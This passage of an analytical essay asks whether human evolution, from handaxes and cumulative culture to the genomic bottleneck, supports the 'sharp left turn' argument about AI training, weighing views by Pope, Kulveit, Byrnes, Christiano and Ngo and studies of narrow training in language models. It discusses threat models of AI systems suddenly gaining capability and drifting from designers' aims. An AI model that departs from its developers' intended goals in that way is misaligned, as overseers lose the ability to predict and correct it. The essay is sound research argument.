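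Individual sites fit less well. Barras (2024) describes *Homo erectus* at Gona, in Ethiopia, who made handaxes about 1.6 million years ago, although at least some of them had brains less than half the size of ours. The longest sequences in Paige's sample all date from the last 12,000 years, when brains were no longer growing. Paige connects these sequences with farming villages and craft specialists. In Hawaii, a privileged class of experts made stone adzes that few present-day knappers could copy.

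We would also expect a slow start if people invent mainly by combining things they already have. Five techniques make 10 possible pairs, ten make 45, and twenty make 190. Most pairs will be useless, but the number worth trying still grows much faster than the number of techniques. A population could therefore take a very long time to get from five techniques to ten and then speed up without anybody becoming cleverer, so the late acceleration is weak evidence for a change in the brain.

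### Was there a human revolution?

Archaeologists called the art, ornaments and specialised tools that appear in Europe from about 45,000 years ago "behavioral modernity". A sudden change in the brain was once a popular explanation for it, and some archaeologists thought a late genetic mutation had made it possible. That would have strongly supported premise 3, since one change in individual minds would account for nearly everything that followed.

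Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this idea in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), arguing that archaeologists had mistaken the arrival of modern humans in Europe for the origin of modern behaviour. In Africa, blades, bone tools, pigments, fishing and long-distance exchange appear tens of thousands of years earlier, and at different times rather than all together. Later finds have strengthened their case, including beads from Blombos Cave in South Africa, which Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition with Eleanor Scerri Manuel Will* dates to 76,000 years ago.

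In *The revolution that still isn't* (2023), Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will agree with McBrearty and Brooks that there was no revolution, but they don't think innovations built up steadily across Africa either. Innovations came and went at different times in different regions. Corbey and colleagues likewise mention that many markers of modern behaviour turn up at African sites from about 90,000 years ago, disappear between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and come back later. A population could easily lose a craft if the people who knew it died or moved away, but it would not be expected to cross back over a mental threshold. Scerri and Will therefore put more weight on how populations were spread out and connected than on any change in the brain.

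American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* describes how local styles became more distinct in the European Upper Palaeolithic, which began about 45,000 years ago. An archaeologist can easily tell whether a carved bone point from this period comes from Spain, France or Germany, while earlier stone tools vary within a much narrower range. Such local styles are a sign of strong traditions, but their absence is poor evidence of less capable minds. Some living African foragers own few things that would last, so an archaeologist who dug up their camps would find hardly any trace of symbols.

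Neanderthals provide another check, because their ancestors separated from ours more than half a million years ago and their brains had a different shape. Paige compared six toolmaking sequences by Neanderthals or *Homo heidelbergensis* with eleven by *Homo sapiens* from before 12,000 years ago. The Neanderthal or *heidelbergensis* sequences had 9 to 13 steps, with a median of 10.5, and the *Homo sapiens* sequences had 7 to 15, with a median of 10. He infers that the capacity for cumulative culture probably goes back to a shared ancestor.

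With so few sequences, Paige could easily have missed a real difference. He also counted the kinds of stone technology at 122 sites, and the median was 6.5 for the Neanderthal group and 8 for *Homo sapiens*. He calls this difference insignificant too, but he reports a p-value of 0.02, which most researchers would count as significant. *Homo sapiens* may have had a somewhat wider range of tools, but the evidence is against a large gap, and whatever later allowed our species to reach the Moon is not evident in the stone tools of its first 200,000 years.

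### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Inventions can accumulate only if somebody improves them, and people disagree about how much understanding that takes. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and a well-placed imbalance gives it a quicker start.

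Derex and colleagues arranged people in chains of five. Each person had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two settings and their speeds. The wheels became faster along the chain. Yet when the researchers showed people pairs of wheels and asked which would go faster, those at the end of a chain did no better than those at the beginning. In a second version, participants could also write down their theories for the next person, but this didn't speed up progress. People tended to pass on a theory about only one of the two factors, and whoever received it stopped exploring the other.

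This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that techniques such as Netsilik seal hunting could have improved without anyone knowing exactly why they worked. It does not show that minds are unimportant, because the participants were adults who understood what a wheel was for, could compare two speeds, and chose sensible changes to try. The wheel also had only four moving parts and gave an exact score within seconds, whereas people might need years to find out whether a new way of treating a poisonous plant was better.

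O'Brien and Bentley (2020) agree with researchers who trace the origin of cumulative technology to technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical things work. But they are wary of inferring the history of technology from modern experiments in simulated settings. That caution applies to the wheel experiment, which shows that a group's technology can improve beyond what its members understand, but not how much they needed to understand to begin with.

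### Tasmania and the size of populations

Tasmania is Henrich's example of a population that lost skills through isolation. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and perhaps 4,000 people lived there afterwards. The Tasmanians' ancestors made bone tools and ate fish, but both disappear from the archaeological layers by about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a much smaller set of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland.

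Henrich explained this in 2004 with a simple model. Everyone in a population of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies fall short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Copies also vary, by an amount β, so now and then a learner does better than the model. From one generation to the next, the average skill changes by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is what the group loses to bad copying. The second is what it gains from having many learners, one of whom may get lucky and become the person the next generation copies. Skill holds steady when N = e^(α/β − 0.577), which takes about 620 people if α is seven times β and about 1,670 if it is eight times β. Because a slightly harder skill needs a much larger population to sustain it, a shrinking group should lose its most difficult skills first, even though brains in the model never change.

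Krist Vaesen and colleagues replied in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They objected, among other things, that the model assumes everyone can find and copy the most skilled person alive. If children learn from their own parents instead, ln N drops out of the formula and population size makes no difference. The handaxe paper by Corbey, Vaesen and others cites several studies that found no link between population size and tool complexity among recent hunter-gatherers.

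The first objection is strong against the exact formula but weaker against the general idea, because learners can gain from having more than one hunter to choose from even if they don't find the best one on the island. The lack of a link among hunter-gatherers is more damaging, although a census is an imperfect measure of how many teachers people have when groups trade and intermarry with their neighbours. A band of 200 people with many visitors may have more teachers than an isolated group of 1,000.

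Tasmania is a single case with other possible explanations. Seals and shellfish may have been a better use of people's time than fish, in which case Tasmanians chose to give up fishing rather than forgot how. The Polar Inuit are a more convincing example, because they wanted kayaks and took them up again as soon as somebody showed them how. Population size probably matters for some skills in some circumstances, but it is a weak explanation for everything that changed after 600,000 years ago.

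### What has rotted away

Nearly all of this evidence is stone, but most tools were probably made of other materials. *Searching for the earliest archaeological record* notes that living primates make the great majority of their tools from wood, leaves and grass. The surviving stone could therefore be misleading. An archaeologist who found only the hammers and anvils that chimpanzees use to crack nuts would give them a score of two, because their six-step termite probe would have rotted within a few years.

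Wood occasionally survives when waterlogged sediment keeps air away from it and stops it from decaying. In 2023 Lawrence Barham and colleagues described two logs preserved this way at Kalambo Falls in Zambia, at least 476,000 years old. Someone had cut a notch in the upper log so that it fitted across the lower one, perhaps as part of a platform or walkway above wet ground. Before this find, few archaeologists would have expected anyone that long ago to be joining timbers, and they could not have inferred it from the stone tools.

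The Kalambo Falls logs are less than 600,000 years old, so they don't contradict Paige and Perreault's date, but they do show how much a list of stone-working techniques can leave out. The psychologist Alex Mesoudi, quoted in Scientific American, thinks people may have been improving wooden structures, ropes or nets before 600,000 years ago without leaving any trace. The date is best read as the latest time culture could have begun to accumulate. Accumulation may have started much earlier, perhaps even during the first long phase of brain growth, in materials that haven't survived.

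## Where evolution and machine training differ

Human history is a guide to AI only if training an AI system works enough like natural selection (premise 4). People who compare the two processes disagree about which parts correspond.

### Matching the parts

Yudkowsky and Soares compare gradient descent to natural selection, and the trained network to a human brain. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, instead compares the program that developers write to the genome, and training to a person's learning over a lifetime. Evolution then corresponds to something much smaller than training, such as an automatic search for good settings before training starts.

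Training may also do the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime. An animal starts life with whatever evolution has built into its brain, while a neural network usually starts with random parameters and has to get everything from training. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, suggests that training on labelled examples could be called "supervised evolution" about as accurately as "supervised learning".

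| | Natural selection | Learning in one lifetime | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene is in a population | Connections in one brain | The parameters of one network |
| Objective | Leaving more surviving offspring than others | Inborn rewards, such as food and relief from pain | Low error in predicting text, and later good grades for answers |
| Variety of tasks | Whatever the habitat and rivals present | Whatever that person meets | Whatever the developers include |
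| Feedback per step | One count of offspring for a whole life | Rewards and surprises all day long | A slope for every parameter |
| What the next step inherits | Genes, plus anything parents and others pass on | Nearly the whole brain | Every parameter |
| What starts afresh | Each newborn's own learning | Nothing until death | Nothing until developers begin a new model |

Gradient descent gets far more detailed feedback than natural selection does. If a hominin with sharp eyes and a poor memory raises three children, that number doesn't separate the effect of her eyes from the effect of her memory. Selection can separate the two only over many generations, as the genes for them end up in different combinations. Gradient descent calculates at every step how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, so a network with a billion parameters gets a billion numbers per step.

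Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, roughly estimate the computing needed to repeat evolution by brute force. If the world's 10¹⁹ insects have 100,000 neurons each, they have 10²⁴ neurons in total, and the estimate allows ten times as many to cover other animals. The simplest simulated neuron needs about 1,000 calculations a second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would therefore take around 10³⁷ calculations a second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. An engineer could leave out a lot, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but nobody knows how much computing that would save. Developers have built capable AI systems with far less computing than this, so training is very probably less wasteful than selection.

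Evolution also keeps producing new variation. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes gradient descent as a single round of selection, in which the random starting parameters supply the variation and training strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest. Training the finished network on a new task then tends to destroy what it had learned, unless developers mix in the old examples. Evolution can add to old structures without destroying them, partly because genes control processes of growth. In one experiment, a change to the genes that regulate eye development gave fruit flies eye-like structures on their wings. No single gradient step has a comparable effect, because each step changes the parameters only slightly. If a similar change in gene regulation helped to make human minds general, the nearest equivalent in AI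 would be a change developers make to the program.

AI training also differs from evolution in that developers guide it. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects competition between AI systems to work like natural selection and make them selfish. They reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that AI development is closer to breeding dogs than to evolution in the wild, because engineers foresee some of the effects of a change, borrow ideas from rival companies and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Breeders mostly get the traits they choose. If developers train a system on a wide range of tasks because they want it to be general, and it becomes general, they haven't repeated the surprise in human history described in premise 1.

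### Too little room in the genome

Ngo had suggested to Yudkowsky that people became general partly because of the genomic bottleneck, the inability of genes to carry what parents learn. Zador shows how narrow it is. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which comes to 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections. It takes 37 bits to specify one neuron out of 100 billion, so a full list of the connections would need

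10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) rounds the gap up to at least a millionfold. Selection could never have written an adult's knowledge into a newborn's brain, however useful that would have been, because the genome has too little room. Machine training, by contrast, writes directly into the parameters the finished system uses.

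Training can fill a network with facts and habits, while a small genome forces evolution to compress what it passes on. What it compresses may be instincts, so the genome's size doesn't show that selection had to favour good learners. Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate, and that genes store it as compressed rules for wiring the brain. A foal walks within hours, and a spider can hunt from birth. Deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow that their biological parents dug. An animal that does nearly everything well at birth will usually beat one that needs a month of practice, unless the learner ends up better.

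The genomic bottleneck also can't explain why humans differ from other mammals, because all mammals have it. The human genome is about average in size for a mammal, and the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times larger. A nematode worm with 302 neurons has ample room in its genome to list every connection between them. A koala's genome is too small to do this for its brain, yet koalas are still specialists.

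In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether compression makes a network's abilities more general. They gave each neuron in a large artificial network a binary label, similar to the surface molecules that help real neurons find each other. A small "genomic" network took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the large network on its task and training the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths.

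A network that recognises handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters, and its genomic version had 1,973. The genomic version generated a large network that got 94% of digits right with no further training, compared with 98% after full training. The researchers then tested networks on tasks outside their training.

| First task | New task | Effect of starting from the compressed network |
|---|---|---|
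| Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing | Slightly slower learning than from a random start |
| Photographs of objects and animals | House numbers | As good as copying the entire network, with 92 times fewer numbers |
| Running in a simulated body | Running with gravity 50% stronger | Much faster learning than with the entire network |

The simulated runner's gait explains the best of these results. It learned to run normally with compression, but without it often learned to tumble or slide on its back. Those movements earned as much reward as running but worked badly in stronger gravity. In the photograph experiment, the first layers to process an image helped with house numbers and the last layers hindered.

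So compression can favour patterns that are useful elsewhere, but not reliably. On the photographs, compressed networks started with a higher score but then improved at the same rate as the others, which suggests that the genomic network had stored a skill rather than a better ability to learn. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks built in a similar way coped better as tasks became harder. It attributes this to compression favouring reusable parts, but nobody has yet looked inside those networks to check.

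Training also has a bottleneck, though a milder one. A hypothetical 200-gigabyte language model can't store 50,000 gigabytes of text word for word, so training favours patterns that cover many sentences. The text here is 250 times larger than the model, a far smaller gap than the one between brain and genome. The bottleneck also depends on plentiful, varied data, because a large network trained on one small task can often just memorise the answers.

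### Two updates a second

Quintin Pope's central argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is that in most species, each generation learns a great deal, but all of it is lost when that generation dies, and only a slight change in its genes remains. Humans got around this by passing on some of their knowledge through culture, and the result looked like a sudden leap.

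Pope supports this with a calculation. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, then one person makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365.25 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates before the genes get one. If only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives in the culture, there are still about 126,000 cultural updates for each genetic one. Pope rounds this to 100,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but it treats one update to a brain as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks this overstates the relative speed of genetic evolution, since brains probably learn more from each step. But a generation of selection acts on thousands of genes across a whole population, and most of what a child learns, such as how to walk and who her mother is, does not advance her culture. The estimate still leaves a wide margin for error, because the share of learning that survives in the culture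 would have to fall to about one part in a billion before culture changed as slowly as genes.

Stone tools suggest that culture's speed advantage over selection was once very small. At Pope's rate, culture would do in one generation what takes selection 100,000 generations, or two million years. But people went on making stone tools for more than half a million years after Paige and Perreault's date for the start of cumulative culture. Either very little knowledge survived from one generation to the next, or something else held progress back, such as small populations or less capable brains. Pope's rate fits the last few centuries much better than the Stone Age.

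Pope concludes that AI training has no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. Developers start each new model from scratch, but they use far more computing each time. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the latest, so recovering their learning would save little computing. Some researchers have built training methods with an inner and an outer process. In one, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer, whereas Pope estimates the corresponding factor for human evolution at about a billion. Later researchers got about the same performance from that method after removing nearly all of the inner part.

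Pope also thinks people became so broadly capable because each generation gave the next a wider and better range of things to learn from, not because of a small change to the brain. If so, an AI system would become more general as its training data broadened, and evolution would give no reason to expect a sudden jump in generality without broader data. Like Henrich's similar view of human history, this has trouble explaining why Herrmann's apes learned almost nothing from demonstrations even though they grew up around people.

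Pope does think AI could advance very fast, either because AI systems help with AI research or because they gather their own training data. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies. But he regards both mechanisms as new, and thinks people should study them directly instead of inferring their effects from what happened to our ancestors.

### Did other animals lose everything they learned?

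Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Pope had the biology wrong. Animals already had many ways of passing things on besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. About a tenth of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing, which suggests monkeys were already well equipped for imitation. Kulveit asked why other species had not begun passing on more knowledge long before, if doing so would have been so valuable.

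One reader answered that a dam does not show an animal how to build one, and that most of these channels carry very little information compared with speech. Pope could also restate his claim to say that other animals lack improvement from one generation to the next. The evidence from chimpanzees fits this version. They have local traditions of tool use, but nothing they make is clearly beyond what one chimpanzee could invent.

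Kulveit proposes instead that culture began a second kind of evolution, in which ideas spread and compete much as genes do. This could start abruptly. If each person who knows a technique passes it on to an average of 0.9 others, 100 people who know it will have about 35 successors after ten rounds. If the average is 1.1, they will have about 260. Slightly better teaching or a few more neighbours could therefore spread a technique that would otherwise have died out, with hardly any change in the brain.

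He doesn't claim to know that this is what happened. He estimates that genetic evolution has continued for some 10,000 generations in a world that culture had already changed, which hides the original cause. Chihuahuas are more docile than wolves, but that doesn't show that some ancient surplus of docility turned wolves into chihuahuas. Similarly, children's gift for absorbing knowledge might be as much a result of culture as a cause of it.

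Pope argues that we can learn nothing about AI from evolution if we understand what caused the human leap and AI development lacks that cause. Kulveit denies that we understand the cause, which weakens Pope's conclusion more than his criticism of the analogy. But if nobody knows what caused the leap, Yudkowsky and Soares can't be sure that training contains the cause either.

### How much is the human leap worth as evidence?

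The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Pope on different grounds. He argued that if people had gained ability slowly and steadily, taking millions of years to build civilisation, everyone would have considered a sudden leap in AI less likely. In his view, the leap that did happen must therefore be at least some reason to consider one more likely.

Pope replied that evidence supports a theory only if it was more likely under that theory than under the alternative. He thinks the human leap was almost certain under either theory, because the loss and recovery of learning explains it without any general law about learners outpacing the process that made them. A slow, steady rise would have contradicted nearly everything he believes about how such processes work.

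They disagree about a single number, the chance of the human leap if there is no general tendency of this kind. Suppose that someone starts out 30% confident in the general tendency, and thinks that it would have made the leap certain. If the leap was 99% likely without it, Bayes's rule gives

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.99) ≈ 30.2%

which is almost no change. If the leap was only 50% likely without it, confidence rises to about 46%. Pope needs something like the first figure. Given how many explanations of the leap are still in contention, that seems too confident, so human history probably deserves a modest amount of weight.

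Mowshowitz also thought that AI systems doing AI research would closely resemble people working out how to teach other people. Pope rates that similarity as low, and rates AI systems that collect training data as moderately similar to human culture.

### Judging ideas and building on them

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope explains only part of how culture works. Progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope's argument is mainly about sharing. Language models already take in human knowledge on a vast scale, so they have no leap left to make there, but Byrnes thinks they could still make one in judging ideas and building on the results.

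His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data. AlphaZero, a chess and Go program from Google DeepMind, could also improve without human data, but the rules of the game determined who had won. Computer programs can likewise check a formal proof. People developed mathematics for thousands of years without such programs because they could tell whether an idea made sense. They use the same judgement in law and military strategy.

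When Byrnes wrote, he thought publicly available AI models could not yet do all this to any significant degree, and no AI had independently proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture. AI systems have since solved some famous open problems. But answers are easiest to check in mathematics, so these successes don't clearly show how well AI systems judge ideas in fields where there is no way to check the answer.

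To replace the comparison with evolution, Byrnes tells a story about a minor goddess called Ev. She designs human beings 100,000 years ago, gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of inborn drives, tests them in Africa and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking Ozempic to suppress the appetite she gave them and playing video games instead of exploring. Ev stands for the developers of a future AI, and the learning people do after she leaves stands for the AI's training and later activity.

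The story matches AI development better than natural selection does, because Ev plans ahead. However, it drops the surprising part of the original argument, that narrow selection can produce general capability. Ev set out to build a general learner and succeeded, so her story illustrates how far such a learner may depart from its designer's expectations, but it gives no reason to think that training on a few tasks will produce one.

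### Selection was not aiming at technology

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a different explanation for the speed of the human rise, and Ngo quotes and assesses it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano points out that selection on chimpanzees hardly favours designing technology or accumulating culture. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made our ape ancestors much better at both, but that selection did not favour. When circumstances changed and those skills became advantageous, these improvements could evolve quickly.

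Selection also doesn't favor a trait because it will help a creature's distant descendants. A person who shares a useful discovery may gain little from it, even if it greatly helps the group. AI developers, by contrast, are always looking for usefulness. Christiano therefore expects the usefulness of AI to grow fairly steadily, with few big improvements left untried for years.

Ngo considers three reasons why other animals have so little culture, and gives rough odds for which is the most important.

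| Possible reason | Ngo's estimate |
|---|---|
| Culture is not much use to animals without other abilities close to ours | 40% |
| It would be useful, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% |
| It is too complex for them to evolve | 15% |

Christiano's argument depends on the second of these reasons. Ngo supports the first with experiments on how accurately people pass skills to one another. If each copy succeeds with probability p, a skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) links in a chain. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles that average from 10 links to 20, and raising it to 99% gives 100. Culture could become valuable quite suddenly as general abilities improved, even if selection had favoured it from the start. Something similar might happen with an AI system.

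Ngo also doubts that developers will notice every simple improvement. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version. Developers may also train for whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over, as Ngo thinks happened with GPT-3. He put the chance that simple changes would have given apes culture at 50%, and the chance that people will continually pursue all such changes to AI at 30%. If Christiano's argument requires both, and they are independent, the combined chance is 15%. Another commenter objected that the argument doesn't require clever developers, only that they search for usefulness, even clumsily.

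That objection seems right about whatever developers measure. But Christiano also says that features nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time, in human technology as well as in evolution, so an AI system could still suddenly gain an ability that no test covers. His argument therefore limits the human precedent to abilities that developers are not looking for, and the leading AI companies are looking for general capability.

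### What one successful lineage can prove

Our existence proves that natural selection can produce general minds, but we can't infer from it how often selection does so, just as we can't infer from one winning lottery ticket how many tickets lost. Predicting the result of a training run requires something closer to that frequency.

Philosophers have sometimes been too quick to draw conclusions about machines from evolution. Shulman and Bostrom examine David Chalmers's argument that engineers can probably produce human-level intelligence before long, since evolution has already produced it. They point out that this assumes evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produced intelligence like ours, the inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had succeeded, because the other planets would have no one to observe its failure.

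Suppose that selection of the kind our ancestors went through produces a general mind either in one lineage out of 10 ("often") or in one out of 100,000 ("seldom"), and that both seem equally likely at first. Suppose also that the universe is large enough for some lineage to succeed in either case. An outsider who picks a lineage at random and finds a general mind should become almost certain of "often", because that result is 10,000 times likelier under "often" than under "seldom". But we didn't pick our lineage at random. Only a lineage that succeeded can ask how often selection produces a general mind, so whoever asks will find a success in their own lineage in either case.

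Shulman and Bostrom contrast this with echolocation, the use of echoes to find prey. People could have evolved on a planet without bats, so the presence of bats on Earth is evidence about how common echolocation is. In the table, one hypothesis is that echolocation exists on every comparable planet, and the other is that it exists on only 1% of them.

| Observation | Chance if common | Chance if rare | Probability of "common" afterwards |
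|---|---|---|---|
| A lineage picked at random has a general mind | 10% | 0.001% | 99.99% |
| Our own lineage has a general mind | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Earth has animals that echolocate | 100% | 1% | 99% |

This reasoning follows the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should think of yourself as randomly chosen from all observers. A rival principle, the self-indication assumption, adds that your existence favours theories on which there are more observers. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. Before learning anything else, someone using only self-sampling considers heads and tails equally likely, while someone who adds self-indication considers tails 100 times more likely. In the example above, self-indication would favour "often" by 10,000 to one.

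Our existence is therefore much stronger evidence under self-indication than under the other view. The trouble with self-indication is that it overwhelms almost any other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if biology made their one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ theory a trillion trillion times more probable than its rival, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the theory is false. Even if general minds do evolve often, this wouldn't show that narrow tasks produce them, since the lineages that succeed may all have faced varied tasks.

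### Evidence from other lineages

Animals outside our ancestry are better evidence, because people could have existed without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved tool use and complex learning separately from us. Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolution can produce abilities like these from a primitive nervous system without extraordinary luck.

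However, none of those animals does physics. Shulman lists possible explanations in slides on the same subject. Human-level intelligence may still be fairly easy to evolve, the step to it from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee may be very difficult, or the shared ancestor may have happened to have a kind of brain that was easy to extend. A crow's brain might also work in a way that can't develop much further, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without being a step towards a general mind.

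Klotz (2026) notes in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that sharks have lasted for over 400 million years and horseshoe crabs for over 450 million without anything like general intelligence. Selection for reproductive fitness therefore doesn't produce general intelligence by itself. But sharks never depended on making tools or outwitting allies, so we can learn little from them about what happens to a lineage that does.

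If many lineages had lived like early hominins and only one had become general, that would be stronger evidence that general minds are hard to evolve. Even then, the first to succeed might have stopped the others. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) call this "pulling up the ladder" in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. *Homo sapiens* may have taken over the way of life that another clever species needed, and perhaps helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction. Other cases of general intelligence may have left no trace. The absence of a second species like ours is therefore weak evidence that general minds are hard to evolve.

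The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that humans appeared so late in the Earth's habitable lifetime that our evolution probably depended on one or two extremely unlikely steps. He suggested that the last advance in the human brain was one of them. In models of this kind, if intelligent life evolves on a planet, such steps are usually spread fairly evenly through the planet's history up to that point. The six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees are only about 0.13% of the Earth's history, so two such steps in that time would be a remarkable coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was very probably at most one.

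Mills and colleagues doubt that human evolution depended on highly improbable steps, as Carter's model holds. They think humans may have appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to become habitable for complex animals, for instance by acquiring enough oxygen. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and don't claim to have disproved it. If Carter was right that the evolution of the human brain was improbable, that step alone would make our ancestors a bad guide to what selection usually produces.

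Nobody can rerun hominin evolution to see how often narrow selection produces general capability, so the evidence comes from one lineage that happened to succeed. Developers can run a training program many times, change the tasks and count the failures.

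## What narrow training of AI systems has produced

Most experiments on narrow training start with a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Such a model is a poor stand-in for an early hominin, so it matters how broad a system's training was before the narrow training began.

| Case | Example | Can it test whether narrow tasks produce general ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks from scratch | A network that learns only Go | Yes |
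| One objective over broad data | A language model that learns to predict text of every kind | No, because the tasks are broad |
| Narrow further training of a broad model | A language model that then practises only mathematics | Partly, because the ability may come from the earlier training |

### One algorithm, separate networks

AlphaZero is the best-known case of narrow training from scratch. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these to explore likely continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the final results, so the system plays better in the next games.

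Google DeepMind used this algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate network for each. The Go network cannot take a chess position as input. It has outputs for 362 moves, one for each point on the board and one for passing, while the chess network has outputs for 4,672.

*If Anyone Builds It* counts AlphaGo's algorithm as more general than Deep Blue because it also worked for other games. The algorithm is more general, but people wrote it and deliberately made it so by removing whatever applied only to Go. The argument from handaxes is about what training produces. According to that argument, a brain shaped by selection for knapping could also learn chess, and no Go network has done anything comparable.

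A system can become far better than any human at a very hard task, such as Go, without becoming general. Yudkowsky could reply that Go doesn't require the very general kind of learning he had in mind, because its rules never change and the program has them from the start. That is fair, but it means that a task's difficulty isn't enough, and that something else about the task or the learner has to make the learning general.

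*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to what the argument needs. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to the state of their neighbours, and in a neural cellular automaton a small neural network supplies the rule for those changes. The researchers first trained models to predict how such grids would develop, then trained them on ordinary text, mathematics and code. The grid training helped models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters learn up to 1.6 times faster and lowered their perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, by up to 6%. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as unsure as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and a 6% improvement would bring that to 18.8.

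Preparing models on the grids helped them learn language more than the same kind of preparation with web text did, even though the grids' patterns were meaningless. The benefit was modest, and the models still had to learn language from text. The researchers think the grids helped because they contained many different structures, which would make this result better evidence for training on varied tasks than for training on narrow ones.

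### One objective, every kind of text

A language model's first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, has a single measure of success. For a text of T tokens, the error is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(wₜ)

where p(wₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model considered 50% likely adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it considered 1% likely adds 4.6.

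Many different skills lower a language model's prediction error. A model has to multiply to predict the end of "12 boxes of 17 eggs make 204 eggs". It may need to know which countries signed a treaty to predict the end of a sentence about it. The next line of a computer program may depend on something 200 lines earlier. Nobody scores the model separately on arithmetic, history and programming, but it can't reduce its error very far without getting better at all of them.

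Rare skills barely change the average. If one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication, and the model's probability for those answers rises from 1% to 90%, L falls by only 0.0000045. This is one reason models need so much text and so many parameters before they learn such skills.

Both Yudkowsky and people who think hominins faced varied tasks would expect training on varied tasks to produce broad ability. We can't use such training to determine who is right about narrow tasks, because it doesn't involve any.

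### Practising only mathematics

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of narrow tasks by training a broad model further on one subject. They usually use one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and a program rewards it when the final answer is right.

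In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 published models that did well at mathematics and found that most had not improved at other things. Models trained by reinforcement learning did best. To check that the training method was responsible, the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems in different ways.

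The copy trained by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's detailed reasoning rose from 60.4% to 85.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, but fell from 69.2% to 42.3% on a test of following instructions. The copy trained by reinforcement learning reached 87.8% on MATH500 and also improved on all eight tests of other skills.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a transferability index:

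index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

An index of 100 would mean that the other skills improved as much as mathematics did, relative to their starting scores. The copy trained by reinforcement scored 79.6 for other kinds of reasoning, but most of that comes from one planning test, ACPBench, on which its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the published scores give an index of about 15.

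There is good reason to doubt the planning result. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later repeated the reinforcement learning with the same base model and mathematics problems from the same collection. They measured the base model at 54.3% on ACPBench before any further training, so much of the apparent gain in the earlier study may have come from learning to give answers in the form the test expected. Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions.

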